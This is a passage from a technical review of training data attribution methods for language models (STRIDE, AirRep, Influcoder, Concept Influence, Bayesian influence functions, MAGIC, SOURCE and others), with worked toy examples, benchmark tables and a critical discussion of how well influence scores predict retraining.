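STRIDE assigns each training example to the same number of randomly chosen subsets. It then keeps the finished model frozen and learns a small correction to its output, called a steering operator, for each subset. This avoids training a separate model on each subset and comparing the models' outputs, which would be ideal but would take far too much computation.

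As the frozen model reads a text, it produces activations $h$ (the numbers one layer passes to the next) and raw scores $o$ for the possible next tokens. A small network $B$, shared by all subsets, compresses the activations from a late layer to 32 numbers. Each subset $k$ has its own weights $a_k$, which turn those numbers into a change in the scores:

$$\tilde o_k=o+B(h)\,a_k.$$

Dagli and colleagues train $B$ and all the $a_k$ together with three losses. The fidelity loss falls when an operator improves predictions on texts in its own subset. The stability loss rises when an operator changes predictions on other texts. The linearity loss rises when the operators' combined effects don't fit a sum of contributions from individual examples.

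To attribute a query, STRIDE applies every operator in turn and records how much each one lowers the query's loss. With $K$ subsets, this gives $K$ measurements.

Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as fitted to the effects of real retraining, but their training procedure uses no retrained models. They train each operator to make a model that has already seen the whole corpus fit one subset better. This may approximate training on the subset well, but only a comparison with retrained models can show whether it does.

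The linearity loss also builds an assumption into the measurements, because it pushes the operators to behave as if influences were always additive. Without this loss, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on the largest model fell from 0.167 to 0.092.

### Recovering individual influences by sparse regression

Let $M$ be a matrix with one row per subset and one column per training example. Each entry is 1 if the example belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. If a subset's influence is the sum of its examples' influences, the measurements $y$ and the unknown influences $w$ satisfy $y\approx Mw$. The largest setting has 1,000 equations for about 11.4 million unknowns, so infinitely many sets of influences fit the measurements.

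STRIDE chooses among them with the Lasso, a regression method that prefers solutions with few nonzero values:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\ \tfrac12\|y-Mw\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

The first term measures the misfit, and the second adds up the influences' absolute values. Recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few combined measurements is called compressive sensing.

A small case shows why this needs sparsity. Suppose there are four subsets and six training examples, and each example belongs to a different pair of subsets. If the measurements are (2, 2, 0, 0), the unique solution with the smallest total influence assigns 2 to the example in subsets 1 and 2 and zero to the rest.

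Now suppose two examples matter, one in subsets 1 and 2 and the other in subsets 3 and 4, each with an influence of 1. The measurements are (1, 1, 1, 1). They would be the same if the two influential examples were instead the one in subsets 1 and 3 and the one in subsets 2 and 4, or if all six examples had an influence of 1/3. These solutions all have the same total influence, so the Lasso can't distinguish between them. More subsets would remove the ambiguity.

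The number of subsets needed to identify $k$ influential examples out of $n$ grows in proportion to $k\log(n/k)$. Dagli and colleagues prove that this many subsets allows exact recovery if influences add up perfectly, the measurements contain no noise and any small group of examples is spread over mostly different subsets. With $k=50$ and $n=11.4$ million, the formula gives 617, and they use 1,000 subsets. The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out a constant factor and real measurements are noisy.

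### Whether influence is sparse enough

The sparsity assumption is that only a few training examples affect a given output. It doesn't require the model itself to be sparse, and the pretraining tests used ordinary dense transformers.

The evidence that influences are sparse is weak. STRIDE's solutions for pretraining data had a median of 53 to 56 nonzero influences per query, but the Lasso tends to produce short lists whether or not the true influences are sparse. Dagli and colleagues also found concentrated influence in small image classifiers, but they too examined the recovered scores.

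However, Grosse and colleagues found that about half or more of the positive influence in their 22-billion-parameter model lay outside the top 1% of sequences. One percent of 11.4 million is 114,000 examples, and recovering that many would take about 525,000 subsets by the same formula. STRIDE might still find the few strongest examples, but the combined effect of the weaker ones would act as noise.

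Fine-tuning data look even less sparse. On FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks, the median solution had 32,873 nonzero influences among about 100,000 examples, which would require roughly 37,000 subsets under the formula. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the most influential tenth of examples accounted for only 18% of the influence. Individual scores mean little when influence is this spread out, even if their sums over large groups are still useful.

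### STRIDE's accuracy and speed

Dagli and colleagues trained four Nanochat models, from 286 million parameters on 2.7 billion tokens to 1.38 billion parameters on 18.2 billion tokens. For each model size, they computed the LDS from 256 random subsets, each containing about 30% of the data, and averaged it over 500 queries.

The strongest baseline was AirRep, a text encoder that Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025). Another baseline, GTE-Small, is a general-purpose text encoder with no connection to the model under study. The running times are for the largest model.

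| Method | LDS, 286M | LDS, 537M | LDS, 897M | LDS, 1.38B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | not feasible | 116.1 (extrapolated) |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 (extrapolated) |
| GTE-Small | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |

STRIDE had the highest LDS at every model size, but all the scores are low. On the largest model, GTE-Small reached about three quarters of STRIDE's LDS in less than a third of the time. LoGra ran at rank 8, which keeps only 64 numbers per weight matrix. Li and colleagues found that LoGra's accuracy on GPT-2 more than doubled with larger projections, so larger projections could probably have improved its score here too.

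In the paper, Dagli and colleagues report that STRIDE is more than 12 times as fast as AirRep, and on the *STRIDE* project page they report 13 times, but the hours in the table give 11.7. Much of this speed-up may come from differences in software. AirRep's encoder is a further-trained version of GTE-Small with one extra matrix, but using a ready-made AirRep encoder took 105 hours and using GTE-Small took 3. If AirRep encoded text as fast as GTE-Small, its total time would be about 14 hours, and STRIDE would be only 1.4 times as fast.

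STRIDE replaces the gradient sweep, the inverse Hessian and the gradient database with one-time operator training, which took 9 of the 9.9 hours. Each query then takes about 6.5 seconds. By a rough estimate, a single forward pass over 18.2 billion tokens would take one H100 GPU more than 9 hours, so the operators probably trained on only a sample of the corpus. If training skipped an example, the measurements contain no information about it, but the regression can still score it based on the subsets it belongs to.

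STRIDE did less well at finding particular examples. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on web text mixed with math problems (each repeated 100 times), then used those problems as queries. STRIDE placed the matching training text among its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores for 32.6% of the queries, compared with 62.1% for LoGra. Searching both methods' lists raised the rate to 74.2%, partly because it allowed more candidates.

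The tail-patch results were also weak. One training step on STRIDE's top examples changed the query's log-probability by almost the same amount as one step on random examples. The largest difference was 0.0125 per token, and the differences varied in sign.

### AirRep: learning from measured effects

AirRep uses retrained models. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B 10,000 times, each time on a random subset of 1,000 examples, and measured each resulting model's loss on held-out texts. They then trained GTE-Small, a 30-million-parameter model, to predict which of two subsets would help more with a given text.

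The encoder $E$ turns each text into 384 numbers. For a query $x$ and a subset $S$, AirRep calculates

$$f(x,S)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i\,E(x)\cdot E(z_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|E(x)\cdot E(z_i)|}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{|E(x)\cdot E(z_j)|}}.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ keep many irrelevant examples from diluting the contribution of a few relevant ones. If a subset contains two examples whose products with the query are 3 and 0, an ordinary average gives 1.5, while AirRep's weighted average gives 2.86. Sun and colleagues chose this design because they observed that each query depended on only a few training examples.

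AirRep had an average LDS of 0.262 on four fine-tuning datasets kept out of its encoder's training. GTE-Small without this training scored 0.077. The best LoGra setting scored 0.185 and stored 48 times as many numbers per example as AirRep. AirRep also processed examples about 80 times faster than the gradient methods.

STRIDE and AirRep each led on two of these four datasets. Dagli and colleagues reused Sun and colleagues' published baseline scores, but took LoGra's from its smaller setting. LoGra's larger setting scored 0.198 on FLAN, slightly above STRIDE's 0.193. On SafeRLHF, AirRep scored 0.461 and STRIDE 0.400, but the STRIDE test used only five subsets, so the ranking is very coarse.

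Once trained, AirRep needs no gradients or Hessian, and its records are tiny. However, training it requires 10,000 fine-tuning runs, which together process as much data as fine-tuning on a 100,000-example dataset 100 times. This one-time computation is worthwhile only if the encoder is used for many searches.

Sun and colleagues report that the encoder also works for other models, so the computation used to train it can be spread over more of them. But AirRep's scores depend only on the text, so they can't show whether a particular model learned anything from a passage. When Dagli and colleagues ran a ready-made AirRep encoder on the repeated mathematics problems, it found the matching text for 89.8% of the problems the model had memorised and 94.2% of those the model hadn't.

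### Influcoder: imitating the gradient rankings

Producing training labels from gradients takes less compute than fine-tuning thousands of models. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes gradients for a small sample of training examples and queries and trains an encoder to reproduce the resulting scores. The encoder then processes the rest of the dataset without gradients.

It learns scores that are cosines between gradients of LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. The training loss combines the correlation over a whole batch with a term that gives extra weight to each query's most influential examples.

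Influcoder's encoder, which has 68 million parameters, processed examples 35 times faster than LoGra did on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It was still 18 times faster when LoGra used a 1.7-billion-parameter model as a substitute. With as few as 300 training samples, Influcoder also reproduced the 4-billion-parameter model's rankings better than the gradient methods did on smaller models. But the ranking comparison favours Influcoder, because it scores each method by agreement with the same rankings the encoder was trained to reproduce.

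Kachler and colleagues also tested the methods on two practical tasks with Pythia-1B. The first was to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000, and the second was to find the training texts that stated a given fact.

| Method | Toxicity: average precision | Toxicity: time | Facts: found in top 50 | Facts: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 126 s, plus 247 s set-up | 46.0% | 7 s, plus 462 s set-up |
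| The same encoder, untrained | 0.544 | 126 s | 27.9% | 8 s |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.631 | 1,373 s | 49.3% | 889 s |
| LESS, with LoRA gradients | 0.659 | 4,801 s | 49.9% | 2,607 s |

Influcoder computes gradients only for the sample and stores as few as 512 numbers per example. Computing these gradients and training the encoder is one-time work. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the savings over LoGra exceed this work after about 25,000 examples.

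It avoids approximating the inverse Hessian only by ignoring curvature. The encoder also learns any errors in the gradient cosines. Kachler and colleagues warn that accuracy drops considerably on kinds of text missing from the sample, which is a serious drawback for a web corpus. They also didn't test the scores by retraining.

### Concept Influence: asking about a trait

Developers often care more about a general tendency, such as giving harmful advice, than about a single answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) represents such a tendency as a direction $v$ in a layer's activations. It replaces the query gradient in the influence function with the gradient of $v\cdot a(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the layer's activation on a test text. The rest of the calculation, including EK-FAC, stays the same.

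This approach answers a different question but still has all three computational demands. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence function, and neither figure includes fitting EK-FAC. The approach also requires finding a suitable direction, which only has to be done once.

Kowal and colleagues save time by simplifying the formula further. They first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, then do the same with the matrix that links activation changes on the training text to those on the test text. This leaves $v\cdot\nabla_aL(z)$, which measures whether training on $z$ would push activations along $v$. They approximate it by comparing activations on the training answer with activations on the model's own answer. This "projection difference" took 142 seconds. The "vector filter" also drops the model's own answer and calculates only $v\cdot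 a(z)$. It took 57 seconds, making it about 20 times faster than the full method.

The vector filter needs no gradients, Hessian or gradient database, but it measures how strongly a text expresses the trait rather than how much training on the text would change the model. If the model already behaves like the text, the text can score high even though training on it would have almost no effect.

Kowal and colleagues tested all these methods by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad advice, offensive opinions, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again and had another model rate the answers for "evil". Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The vector filter did well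 when the training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which don't look evil.

The vector filter did best on real chat data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full OpenAssistant dataset raised its conversation score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples the filter rated safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. This filtering needs only a rough ranking of the data, as does the filtering experiment by Reddy and colleagues.

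### Bayesian influence functions: covariances over nearby models

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, keep the aim of the influence function but avoid the inverse Hessian. They sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model and record how the losses on the training examples and the query vary. If an alteration that makes the model worse on a training example usually makes it worse on the query too, the two probably depend on the same parameters. The score is the negative covariance:

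$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,f)=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big).$$

The sampler draws low-loss models more often, so near a minimum of the total loss, with Hessian $H$, the parameter changes have a covariance of roughly $H^{-1}$. To first order, a parameter change $\delta$ alters $L$ by $\nabla L\cdot\delta$ and $f$ by $\nabla f\cdot\delta$. The covariance of these two changes is therefore about $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla L$, which is the product in the influence function.

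For the mean of 1, 2 and 6, the sampler draws $\theta$ from a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/3. A small increase $\delta$ in $\theta$ lowers the loss on the 6 by about $3\delta$, so the covariance between that loss and $\theta$ is $-3\times\tfrac13=-1$ and the score is 1. The score is the effect of adding weight to the 6, so removing the 6 should change the mean by −1, which matches the ordinary influence estimate found earlier.

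To generate the samples, Kreer and colleagues run gradient descent with added noise and a damping-like pull back towards the trained parameters. They don't need to fit or store EK-FAC's matrices, and the gradients in these steps are ordinary batch averages. But they have to run a forward pass over every candidate training example for each sampled model. With the 2,000 samples in their speed test, this takes roughly 670 times as much computation as one gradient sweep over the same examples.

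The method therefore suits small searches. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested, mainly because EK-FAC must be fitted first, even if only a few scores are needed. The same forward passes also give an influence score for every pair of tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, these scores linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle".

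In retraining tests on small image classifiers, the method matched EK-FAC's LDS but took about five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC on Pythia-14M, the only language model that Kreer and colleagues tested by retraining. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling language models well, and have no firm rule for choosing the noise level or the strength of the pull. Their conference slides, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (2026), say the method is currently limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data.

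## Testing influence scores against retraining: MAGIC and later studies

Researchers have compared influence scores with the results of penalised further training, one extra training step, and retraining on random subsets of the data. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses the last of these. These tests measure different quantities, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three effects of the same training example

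A model with one parameter, trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, shows how far these quantities can differ. The parameter starts at zero and moves halfway towards each number once. In the order 1, 2, 6, it goes to 0.5, 1.25 and finally 3.625. In the order 6, 2, 1, it goes to 3, 2.5 and finally 1.75. The order here corresponds to the random seed, which in real training sets the starting parameters and the order of the data.

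We can define the effect of removing the 6 in at least three ways. We can retrain with the same seed, skip the 6, and measure the change, or we can average that change over all seeds (here, the six possible orders). We can also start from the finished model and measure how far it shifts when we remove the 6's pull while penalising changes to its old predictions.

| Effect of removing the 6 | Trained in the order 1, 2, 6 | Trained in the order 6, 2, 1 |
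|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the same seed | −2.38 | −0.75 |
| Average over all seeds | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Local sensitivity of the finished model | −1.19 | −2.13 |

The same-seed effect is largest when the 6 comes last, because no later step dilutes it. But the finished model is then close to 6, so the 6 has a small gradient and the local sensitivity is low. When the 6 comes first, the same-seed effect is small and the local sensitivity is high. If we judged a method by same-seed reruns, one that measured local sensitivity perfectly would therefore rank the two runs in the wrong order.

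Someone investigating why a particular model gave an answer usually wants the same-seed effect. The average effect is more useful for choosing the next model's training data, since that model will have a different seed. An LDS test with several training runs per subset estimates average effects. Local sensitivity measures, such as the tail-patch score, suit questions about small changes to the finished model.

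### What influence functions approximate

Language model training breaks the assumptions behind the influence function. Training stops before the loss reaches a minimum, many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, and the result depends on the random seed.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much these violations matter by dividing the gap between leave-one-out retraining and an influence estimate into five parts.

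The first part, the warm-start gap, arises because influence functions describe changes near the trained parameters, while retraining starts from scratch. Suppose a model has parameters $a$ and $b$, and its two training examples have losses $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(a-3)^2$. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent on both examples ends at (3, −1), where both losses are zero. If we remove the second example and retrain from (0, 0), training ends at (1, 1), the nearest point that fits the first example. If we continue training from (3, −1) without the second example, nothing changes, because that point already fits the first. The influence function also predicts no change, since the second example's gradient is zero there.

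The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters. The non-convergence gap appears when training has stopped early, because continuing without one example also trains the model further on all the others, which may change it much more than the removal does. The last two parts are the linearisation error, from using a first-order approximation, and the solver error, from inverting the Hessian inexactly.

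Bae and colleagues regard the first three parts as differences between questions, and only the last two as errors. Their proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) makes precise the penalised further training that the repaired formula approximates. For trained parameters $\theta^s$, it is the solution of

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

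$D_i$ is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from its old output. With the usual language-model loss, minimising this term amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real next tokens. The second term removes the contribution of example $z$, and the third is the damping penalty.

For the one-parameter model that ended at 3.625, the undamped formula becomes $\tfrac12(\theta-3.625)^2-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12(6-\theta)^2$. Its minimum is at about 2.44, a change of −1.19 from 3.625, which is the local sensitivity in the table. The influence function predicts a change of −0.79, and the difference is linearisation error.

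Bae and colleagues compared the five parts by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each model. The three gaps were larger than the two errors on every neural network they tried, including a two-layer transformer trained on Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. The non-convergence gap was the largest for that transformer. The next table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three reference values on 10% of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

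| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance, so the first two columns show no reliable relationship. The match with the PBRF is much closer, though not as close as the table suggests. LeNet's rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52, so a few large effects may have produced the 0.93.

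### How MAGIC differentiates through training

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) try to predict the output of a model retrained with the same random seed, a task they call single-model attribution. With the seed fixed, the output depends only on the data, so a method could in principle predict it perfectly.

MAGIC treats the whole training run as a function whose inputs are the weights of the training examples, all equal to 1, and whose output is the query value $f$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to an example's weight $w_i$ is used to estimate how $f$ would change if that weight fell to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom call this derivative the exact influence function because it describes the actual training run instead of an ideal minimum.

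Let $s_t$ be the state of training before step $t$, meaning the parameters and the optimiser's running averages. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_i},$$

where the last factor counts only the direct effect of $w_i$ on step $t$. MAGIC starts from the query gradient at the end of training and works backwards. At each step it records how much each example in the batch contributed, then works out how sensitive the query is to the state one step earlier.

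In the run ordered 6, 2, 1, the first step moved the parameter by 3. Each of the two later steps halved that movement, so a quarter of it remained. MAGIC therefore gives the 6 an influence of $3\times0.25=0.75$, which matches the rerun exactly. MAGIC doesn't need to invert a Hessian, because these step-by-step derivatives account for the curvature.

The backward pass needs every training state, in reverse order. With the Adam optimiser, one state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 96 GB in 32-bit precision, so storing 100,000 of them would take 9.6 petabytes. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the rest by repeating parts of the training run. The number of states it stores grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

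### MAGIC's accuracy and its cost per query

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random parts of the training data and retraining with the same seed. With 1% removed, its LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, an open 2-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 instruction examples, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss, while the predictions from EK-FAC and TRAK had the wrong order of magnitude.

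These LDS values are not comparable with those that Li and colleagues measured on GPT-2 by removing half the data and averaging over several runs. MAGIC's test removes far less data and keeps the seed, which suits a first-order estimate of one particular run but puts methods that estimate average effects at a disadvantage. If the seed-specific part of the effects had three times the variance of the average part, and the two were uncorrelated, a perfect predictor of either the average effects or the same-seed effects would correlate at only 0.5 with the other.

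Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would estimate the average effect. That would multiply the computation, which is already MAGIC's main weakness. Each query needs its own backward pass through training and takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. For a model that took a month to pretrain, one query would take three to five months on the same hardware. On CIFAR-10, a single query took MAGIC about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, and EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower. However, their running time hardly grows with the number of queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion.

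MAGIC also needs training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom changed a constant in the Adam optimiser to keep the derivatives from growing too large, and they suggest training for a few hundred steps before attribution starts, which means MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data from those steps. In both language-model experiments they fine-tuned pretrained models, and for Gemma-2B they trained only LoRA adapters, so the results don't show whether MAGIC would work for pretraining.

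The estimates became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%, because a first-order estimate works only for small changes. The two-parameter example is an extreme case. Training eventually reaches (3, −1) for any positive weight on the second training example, so the fully trained model's derivative with respect to that weight is zero, but removing the example completely leads to (1, 1).

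### SOURCE: unrolling in segments

Differentiating through every training step is called unrolling. A year before MAGIC, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced SOURCE, a less demanding approximation, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. At the time, exact unrolling had only been done for models with up to 300,000 parameters.

SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, the average Hessian and the learning rate as constant within each one. It also treats different steps as statistically independent. With a learning rate $\eta$ and $K$ steps in the segment, the effect of an example along a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is its gradient multiplied by

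$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

If $\eta K=10$, this factor is about 1 for a curvature of 1 and 9.5 for a curvature of 0.01. An undamped inverse Hessian would give 1 and 100. SOURCE gives the flat direction, where the curvature is 0.01, a much smaller factor because training was too short for the parameters to move that far. An ordinary influence function with damping of $1/(\eta K)=0.1$ gives 0.91 and 9.1, close to SOURCE's values. Damping can therefore be interpreted in terms of the length of training, and SOURCE calculates the right amount instead of leaving it to the user.

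Each later segment multiplies the effect by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$. After another segment of the same length, almost nothing remains along the steep direction, but 90% remains along the flat one. SOURCE can therefore estimate how much of a pretraining example's effect remains after fine-tuning, much as the two-stage formula by Bao and colleagues does.

SOURCE estimates the average effect over different batch orders, and averaging its scores over several training runs also accounts for different starting parameters. Bae and colleagues approximate the Hessians with EK-FAC and repeat the fit and the gradient sweep for each saved checkpoint. Their experiments use six checkpoints, so this takes six times as much computation as an ordinary EK-FAC influence function. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment needs only one fit and one sweep per segment. SOURCE predicted the effects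 of retraining better than existing methods, especially for models that hadn't converged or had gone through several training stages. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters.

### Negative results and three replies

In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that influence functions often fail to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks, and called the estimates fragile. Grosse and colleagues list three more papers, from 2022 and 2023, that found the estimates inaccurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

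One reply is that the critics were wrong to use retraining as the reference. Grosse and colleagues took this view when they adopted the PBRF as the target for EK-FAC. Scores can approximate the PBRF accurately and still disagree with retraining. But for someone deciding whether to leave a document out of the next training run, agreement with the PBRF matters only if the PBRF predicts the results of retraining, and in the MNIST experiments it could hardly have done so.

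Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reply instead that leave-one-out retraining is noisy. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and define an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. If removing an example shifts the average output by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. The problem gets worse with scale, because single-example effects also tend to shrink as datasets grow.

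The noise argument makes low correlations with a single rerun weak evidence against influence functions, but it isn't evidence in their favour. Averaging over many runs is a fairer test. Li and colleagues ran such a test and found that LoRIF's scores were clearly better than chance but far from accurate.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also point out that features of the output distribution other than its average may matter. In a small regression problem, removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. The usual LDS would miss this effect because it compares only average outputs. They propose versions of the LDS that compare other features of the distribution, such as its variance.

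Their main theoretical result is that the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. They assume that the learning rate decays suitably and that training settles into a minimum, but not that the minimum is unique. In the example with 1, 2 and 6, going through the numbers many times with ever smaller steps would bring both estimates to −1. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 90% late in training. Language models usually see most of their pretraining data only once or a few times, so the theorem gives little assurance about them.

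MAGIC's predictions for retraining with the same seed show that a first-order estimate can be very accurate if it follows the real training process and training is smooth. Some earlier influence estimates therefore probably failed because they approximated the derivative badly or estimated a different one, not because derivatives are generally unable to predict retraining.

### How the optimiser and learning rate affect accuracy

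Methods that follow the training run can still get its details wrong. Many assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), although nearly all language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined this mistake in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*

The difference can be large because AdamW divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. Suppose one parameter usually has gradients around 0.01, another has gradients around 1, and a training example has a gradient of 0.01 for both. SGD moves the two parameters equally in response to that example, whereas AdamW moves the first about 100 times as far. AdamW also carries an example's gradient into later steps through its running averages, so removing the example changes the scaling too.

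Deng and colleagues derived a method called AdamW-influence that includes these effects. To test it, they removed one example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the resulting change in loss with the change the method had predicted. The table shows the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates in three of their four settings.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
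|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for AdamW helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered just as much. A higher learning rate makes the first-order approximation less accurate, and the errors build up over the rest of the run. Predictions were therefore best for examples removed near the end of training, where AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly. Pretraining is long and uses comparatively high learning rates, so the effect of removing an example is probably hard to predict there.

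Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error mainly to the first-order approximation, but the efficient algorithm their method builds on also approximates the curvature, and their measurements don't separate the errors from the two approximations. They didn't test MAGIC, which avoids the curvature approximation. MAGIC's much higher scores may also reflect smoother training and the removal of many examples at once.

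The same pattern appeared when they used the scores to choose training data. Scoring each candidate by its predicted effect a few steps ahead worked at least as well as predicting its effect on the whole run. In a small digit classifier, looking ahead 5 steps worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, and 25 steps worked best at 0.0001.

### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

None of these tests covers pretraining a language model from scratch. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pretrained GPT-2 models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence in which they could detect it from the corpus. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. If only the first model preferred correct test sentences to incorrect ones, it had presumably learned the property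 from the removed sentences. They checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highly.

Filtering worked best for grammar. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative context, was 86% for the full model and 54% for the filtered one, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The effect on facts was much smaller. A model trained on Wikipedia got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right. Removing the sentences that mentioned both of a fact's entities, along with many that mentioned only one, reduced this to 17.3%.

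For the attribution test, Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They searched samples of about 5 million sentences and ranked each sentence by how much more it influenced the correct answer than an incorrect one. The results varied widely:

- For "there are" sentences with quantifiers such as "few", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern.
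- For question structure and for words such as "anymore", the best results were 51%.
- For reflexive pronouns, as in "the boy hurt himself", the figure was 30%, while the keyword search BM25 reached 100%.
- For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both entities in one corpus, and 26% in Wikipedia.

This ranking also needs a matching incorrect answer, which an auditor may not have. Ranking by influence on the correct answer alone gave similar results for facts and two of the grammatical patterns, but not for reflexives or words such as "anymore".

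Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of larger models that also had trouble finding documents that support a fact. In that 2025 study, Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and such documents appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

The scores can be right even when a source is missing, since a sentence without the property can still help a model learn it. "The boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities. The test counted these as misses, although the filter had removed many such sentences too. About 22% of the top sentences look more like errors. They were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these ranked highly because normalising the gradients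 gives extra weight to a name in a very short text.

Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed, which matters most for the results on facts. The full model got 261 Wikipedia facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the net difference was only about 100. If both figures use the same criterion, the filtered model must have got around 160 facts right that the full model got wrong. They suggest that filtering removed competing answers, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain some of the gains and losses.

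Of the three influence methods in the study, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts. Plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest, so correcting for curvature helped even in these small models. The study's design takes far fewer training runs than an LDS test. Researchers could also use it to check PRISM, which Ley and colleagues didn't test by retraining.

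## Building predictions from sparse prototypes: the PRISM architecture

The methods described so far try to explain an ordinary model that is already trained. PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling) changes the model so that each prediction splits into contributions from a few learned vectors called prototypes. Training pulls each prototype towards a group of similar tokens in the training text. To explain an output, a developer can check which prototypes were active and which training texts lie near them.

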